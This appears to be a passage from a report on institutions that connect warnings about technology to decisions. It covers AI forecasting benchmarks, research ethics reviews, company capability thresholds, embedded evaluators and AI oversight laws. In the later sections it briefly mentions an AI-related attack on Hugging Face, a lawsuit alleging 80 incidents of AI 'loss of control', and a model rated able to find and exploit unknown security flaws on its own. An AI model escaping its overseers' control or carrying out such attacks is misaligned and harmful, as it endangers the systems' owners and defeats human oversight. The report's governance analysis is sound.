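*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that the Good Judgment Project had no statistical models for most of its questions, so it used algorithms mainly to combine people's forecasts. Language models can now read the news and answer such questions themselves. Testing them on past events is unreliable because the answers may have been in their training data. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore runs ForecastBench, which tests them on questions about events that have not happened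 yet.

In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. AI models had already overtaken members of the public, and the institute expected them to match superforecasters around late 2026 if the trend continued. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

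AI forecasters could cheaply answer thousands of questions a day and update every answer when the news changes. A government could use them to monitor many possible dangers that expert panels don't have time to cover. But ForecastBench also can score forecasts only once the outcomes are known, so its results so far come mostly from questions about the following weeks and months. The accuracy of AI forecasters on distant events is therefore unproven, as it is for people.

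Combining AI forecasts also needs care. Ten copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so ten forecasts of 70% are little more evidence than one. Models from different companies also share much of their training text. Squaring the odds would make the combined forecast too extreme in both cases.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Researchers absorbed in their work may never ask the questions that forecasting methods help answer. Almost none of the papers that Birhane and colleagues audited from two conferences mentioned harm. Then in 2020, one of those conferences, NeurIPS, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad.

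In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 broader impact statements from the 2020 NeurIPS conference. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138. In about 10% of papers, the researchers effectively declined to discuss impacts, some with just the words "Not applicable". The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. Ashurst and colleagues also found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement, but they call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

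The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those subjects. This is only one case, but it suggests that people look ahead more thoroughly when it is their job than when it is the last task before a deadline.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines what researchers wrote in a random sample of 300 statements.

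| Subject | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| The environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
| The media, including misinformation | 6% |

The most common subject was efficiency, a technical goal that researchers already valued. Some authors praised it without explaining how it would help anyone. Others denied any harm, as in the statement "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts."

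The statements were disappointing as a way to make researchers look further ahead. Only about 10% mentioned when an effect might happen, and these rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. A risk of fraud next month calls for different research than a risk of mass unemployment in 20 years, so a statement without dates gives little guidance.

The conference gave authors little guidance and no clear reward for writing a thoughtful statement. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on their statements. The announcement also came when much of the research was nearly complete. An author who discovers a serious risk the week before a deadline can describe it but is unlikely to start again.

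The requirement clearly changed what researchers wrote. But people can write about a harm without believing in it, and neither study could show whether anyone later changed their research. Every paper had to include a statement, so the studies also had no comparison group.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, on which authors indicated, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, and although the conference allowed an extra page, authors could fill it with something else. The change also made progress harder to track, because researchers could no longer find every discussion of harm under one heading.

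### Making funding depend on review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review asks researchers about possible harms before their research begins. Those who apply to one of the university's large AI funding programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. If the programme wants to fund a project, at least two members of a panel comment on this statement. The panel's members come from fields such as philosophy, medicine, history and computer science. The programme releases no money until the review is finished.

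Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the panel's first year, when it reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked for a further response on all the large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 small proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

One of the large projects planned to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a tutor trained to keep students learning might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room and to consult experts on fairness in education. An early review can thus at least get researchers to discuss systemic consequences such as job losses and unequal schooling.

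The form also needed changes. Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers asked what researchers would do about each risk. Many applicants also wrote about the safety of participants in their experiments, which another university board already reviews.

In a survey after the review, 58% of the researchers who answered said it had influenced the design of their project. Interviewers from outside the review panel and the funding programme then talked to 16 researchers. Only four could name a concrete change. One, an engineer studying buildings, said the panel's strong reaction had led the team to consider making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to shape their work later, five reported no change, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

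Saying that a review had an influence is easier than naming something it changed, so the figure of four in 16 is more informative than the 58%. It still relies on researchers' own accounts. There was no comparison group, about a third of the small projects did not answer the survey, and a few people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. On the other hand, many projects had barely started, so some changes may have come later.

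Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation in a letter that, by November 2024, the review had covered over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. The most common risks were bias, in 80% of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61%. One team was developing a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the form, the researchers realised that someone could use the program to design poisons. They consulted officials and industry leaders, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for more help. The panel then began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

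This is a good example of a review that led to further work, but the people who run the review chose the example, and the letter contains no measured outcomes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could copy the method by requiring a review before teams get something else they want, such as new staff.

### Showing researchers past harms

In their interviews, Do and colleagues found that researchers lack an established method for anticipating consequences. In 2024 some of the same team presented Blip, a tool that collects online articles about the unwanted effects of technology, summarises them and sorts them by subject. A face recognition researcher, for example, can browse harms that earlier systems caused.

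In two studies with 15 computer scientists in total, participants could list more harms, and a wider variety of them, with Blip than from their own knowledge or an ordinary web search. Unlike the Stanford review, Blip has a measured effect, though a small one. The studies tested what people could list soon after using the tool, not whether anyone changed a project or prevented a harm.

Blip also relies on written accounts of past harms. It could have reminded synthetic video researchers about fraud and fakes, but it is better suited to correcting near-term focus than to identifying problems nobody has seen before.

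A funding agency could test whether any of this changes research by randomly assigning half of its successful applicants to use a tool like Blip and go through a review before they start, while the rest follow the usual procedure. Two years later, outside experts who did not know which group each project was in could compare the designs, data and precautions. With 80 projects in each group, the agency would have a good chance of detecting a large effect, such as serious precautions in 50% of the reviewed projects and 25% of the others.

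## Institutions that connect warnings to decisions

A review like Stanford's may persuade researchers that their work could do harm, but researchers often don't decide what happens to it. Exxon and OpenAI both received good warnings from inside the company but failed to act on them. A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time and has a reason to act even when rivals don't.

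Governments and funders have set up public bodies to study new technologies, and have brought outsiders into research while designs could still be changed. AI companies have promised to act when a danger sign appears, and have recently let outside evaluators inspect their work.

### A technology office for Congress

In the 1960s and early 1970s, members of the US Congress complained that they had to judge technical projects on the advice of the people proposing them. Representative Chuck Mosher said Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1972 Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms.

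Committee chairs requested most of the studies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The office's board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and could subpoena witnesses and documents. *The Assessment Process* describes how staff and outside experts reviewed each study and the board authorised its release. The requesting committee then received the report, which the public could also read, and every member of Congress got a summary. The office did not recommend particular policies. Its great advantage was that its warnings went to people who had requested the studies and could write laws.

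It is hard to tell how often Congress acted because of a report from the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 studies and papers, but an article in The Scientist said only that a report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, calls the reports vital in evaluating the Clean Air Act. That act passed two years before the office was created in 1972, so the claim can only be about later changes. The office's study of lie detectors is a better example. In 1983 it found little scientific evidence for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. But unions and civil liberties groups had also wanted a ban, and nobody can say what Congress would have done without the study.

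Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its reports were slow, expensive and sometimes biased. Their main objection was that other agencies could do the work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that people had raised very similar objections before the office opened. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed it, which saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). An encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, argues that the office was hard to defend because its neutrality made it look like just another source of information.

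Others could have done the work of the Office of Technology Assessment, but for a long time they mostly didn't, which counts against the critics' main argument. The Government Accountability Office produced only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, or about one a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old office had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were shorter papers. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it could revive it by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out.

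### An international report without a client

The closest present counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at a 2023 summit in Britain requested. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl led more than 100 experts in writing the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. The British government commissioned the report and provides its secretariat, according to IISD, a research institute.

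Like the American office, the experts don't recommend specific policies, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. But the committee chair who requested the office's study of lie detectors had a bill to consider, while no legislature has to respond to the international report. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, declined to back the 2026 edition. A yearly report also can't help much with a danger that grows in months, and the attack on Hugging Face came five months after publication.

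Because many countries sponsor the report, it is harder to shut down than an office with a single funder. Critics may still repeat the old complaint about duplication, because a United Nations scientific panel has now produced its own preliminary report, which Brookings describes.

### Changing a design while it is still open

Both bodies study a technology from outside. Constructive technology assessment, which began in the Netherlands in the 1980s, instead has users, critics and regulators talk to engineers who are still choosing between designs. Supporters including Arie Rip and Johan Schot hoped this would ease Collingridge's dilemma by letting people adjust a technology as they learned about it, without having to predict everything first.

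David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed a related idea called anticipatory governance. Under this approach, a society builds its ability to imagine several plausible futures, involve the public, and have social scientists work alongside laboratory scientists. *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, 2013) sets out four duties for members of a research project: to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, include other people, and respond to what they learn. Responding is the hardest of these duties because it may require them to give something up.

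The public body funding a British geoengineering project would release money for a trial only after a panel had reviewed it. In 2011 the project's scientists wanted to fly a balloon a kilometre up and spray water from a hose, as a step towards learning whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. The panel was satisfied about safety and regulation but wanted more work on the possible uses of the research and on what the public thought of it, and the funder postponed the trial. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application by people connected with the project.

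The review clearly affected what happened because the funder could withhold money. It is less clear that the review prevented any harm. The water was harmless, and the patent dispute might have ended the trial anyway. Owen also helped to run the review, and evidence for these methods comes mostly from case studies by people who took part. These studies can describe a conversation that changed a scientist's mind, but few have comparison groups and hardly any measure effects on the public. Supporters can fairly answer that it is hard to count harms that didn't happen.

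Frontier developers pose a harder problem because they spend their own investors' money. An outside panel could suggest, for example, that OpenAI limit how its agents communicate, but it could not withhold funding if OpenAI refused.

### Thresholds that trigger action

Companies can bind themselves with an if-then commitment, which names a dangerous ability, a way to test for it, and what the company will do if a model has it. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to adding security protections before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" make chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The advantage is that executives make the decision before they know how much money it will cost them.

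OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

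The threshold changed how OpenAI handled the model, starting while the evidence was still uncertain, which is when a warning is most useful. It didn't stop the model from going on sale, because OpenAI designed the rule so that Critical triggers safeguards and the company can still sell the model if it decides they are good enough. But OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran much of the testing and judged the safeguards itself.

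A company can also rewrite its own rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released its first model under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not fully kept that promise. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current one set out which abilities would require the fourth level.

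The change in February 2026 mattered more. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. If good safeguards would take six months to build and the nearest rival were two weeks behind, the company would have had to wait under the old pledge but could now continue. If every developer had the same exception, at most the leader would have to stop, and in a close race nobody would. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader also takes the greatest risks when the race is close.

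The new policy has some merit. Stopping alone in a close race achieves little, and a company that would break its promise under pressure does better to admit this early, so that governments don't rely on the promise. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November also shows that the company can hold back without the old pledge. But rivals and the public can't plan around a delay that a company chooses at the time.

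### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside experts mostly tested a model shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, because the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation group, wants to test models earlier, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates support it. Companies also had a say in what outsiders published. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

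In September, Anthropic and then Altman promised to give evaluators access like an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk staff, without customer data, legal advice or model designs | Selected models, training data and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
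| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out, though not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms at Anthropic and adds that METR is allowed to publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators there have less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

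OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run that uses rewards, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

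Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right.

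Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule keeps gossip out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold what employees reported. Employees often see trouble first, as they did at OpenAI in May. Apollo may at least say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) raises a broader objection to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, and it takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators,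 has a weaker claim to independence. Anthropic pays for its work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two already run a joint business group.

The most important difference from bank supervision is that the law puts supervisors in banks whether or not the banks want them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. METR can still tell people outside Anthropic things they would not otherwise learn, but how much good that does depends on whether any of them can act on it.

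### The Accord, the laws and the people who speak up

The US federal government has mostly left it to the companies to connect warnings to decisions. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that nobody can enforce. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the audits and make the company fix the problems reported in them.

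By early December the Accord had set deadlines but produced few results. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date too. OpenAI counts its new assessments towards the Accord. The most advanced of these arrangements is METR's work inside Anthropic, which had been under way since October and came from the company's own promise.

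Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such audits, but it is a good question. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a regulator to inspect auditors and restricted what else they could sell to the companies they audit. AI auditing has no such regulator yet.

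Laws can give audits more force. Illinois's AI audit law, SB 315, requires outside checks. The European Union goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers mainly cover models that companies sell or offer in Europe, so they would be harder to use against a model that a company is still testing in private, as OpenAI was in July.

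Courts can also connect warnings to decisions. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a court can use an evaluator's report as evidence, a company takes a greater legal risk by ignoring it, but also has more reason to ask for redactions.

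All these bodies depend on insiders telling the truth. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its special protection mainly covers staff whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer who finds a danger while doing other work may have to rely on weaker general laws. OpenAI recently fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the July attack. The firings may discourage colleagues from reporting dangers, although they don't show that OpenAI was punishing the three employees.

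### What each institution lacks

| Institution | Independence | Access to information | Power to stop work | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | High, but Congress controlled its budget | Subpoenas through its board | None | Little |
| International AI Safety Report | High | Mostly published research | None | Little, but governments in a race can ignore it |
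| Responsible innovation | Varies with the funder | Good within a project | The funder can withhold money | Companies can find other money |
| Company thresholds | None | Complete | Complete, if the company chooses | The company can weaken its own rule |
| Embedded evaluators | Partial | Good, within limits the company sets | None | The company can end the arrangement |
| White House Accord | Companies choose their auditors | Whatever companies provide | Only the companies' own boards | Any company can ignore it |
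| European Union | High | A legal right to ask | Can take a model off the European market | Rivals in Europe face the same rules |

The companies know the most and can stop at once, but they lose the most by stopping. The independent bodies can describe a danger but have to persuade somebody else to act. One remedy is a regulator with inside knowledge, independence and the power to order a stop, which other industries already have. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they see the plant daily, and it can order a shutdown. An AI regulator could do the same by hiring people with the skills of METR's staff and giving them the right to enter the laboratories. It would have to pay enough to compete with the laboratories for them.

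### Delay and the advantage of size

Nuclear regulation also helped to make American plants very expensive, and critics expect something similar from assessments of AI. While officials study a model, patients may wait for a drug it could have helped to find. Suppose a model would bring $100 million in benefits a month, so a two-month review costs $200 million. If the review has a 50% chance of catching a flaw that would do $10 billion of damage, it is worthwhile only if the chance that the model has such a flaw is above 4%. Reviewing every minor update would be wasteful, which is an argument for reviewing only models above some threshold. Reviews also cause less delay when evaluators work alongside developers than when they start after the model is finished.

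Critics also suspect that large companies welcome rules because small rivals can't afford them. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that create a "moat" around them. A fixed cost does burden small companies more. A $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

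Lawmakers can address this by exempting small developers. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This exemption becomes riskier as better methods let smaller companies build more dangerous models, so at some point the rule has to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its developer's revenue. A government could then pay for small companies' audits, or charge large companies a fee and choose the auditors itself. That would also make auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect.
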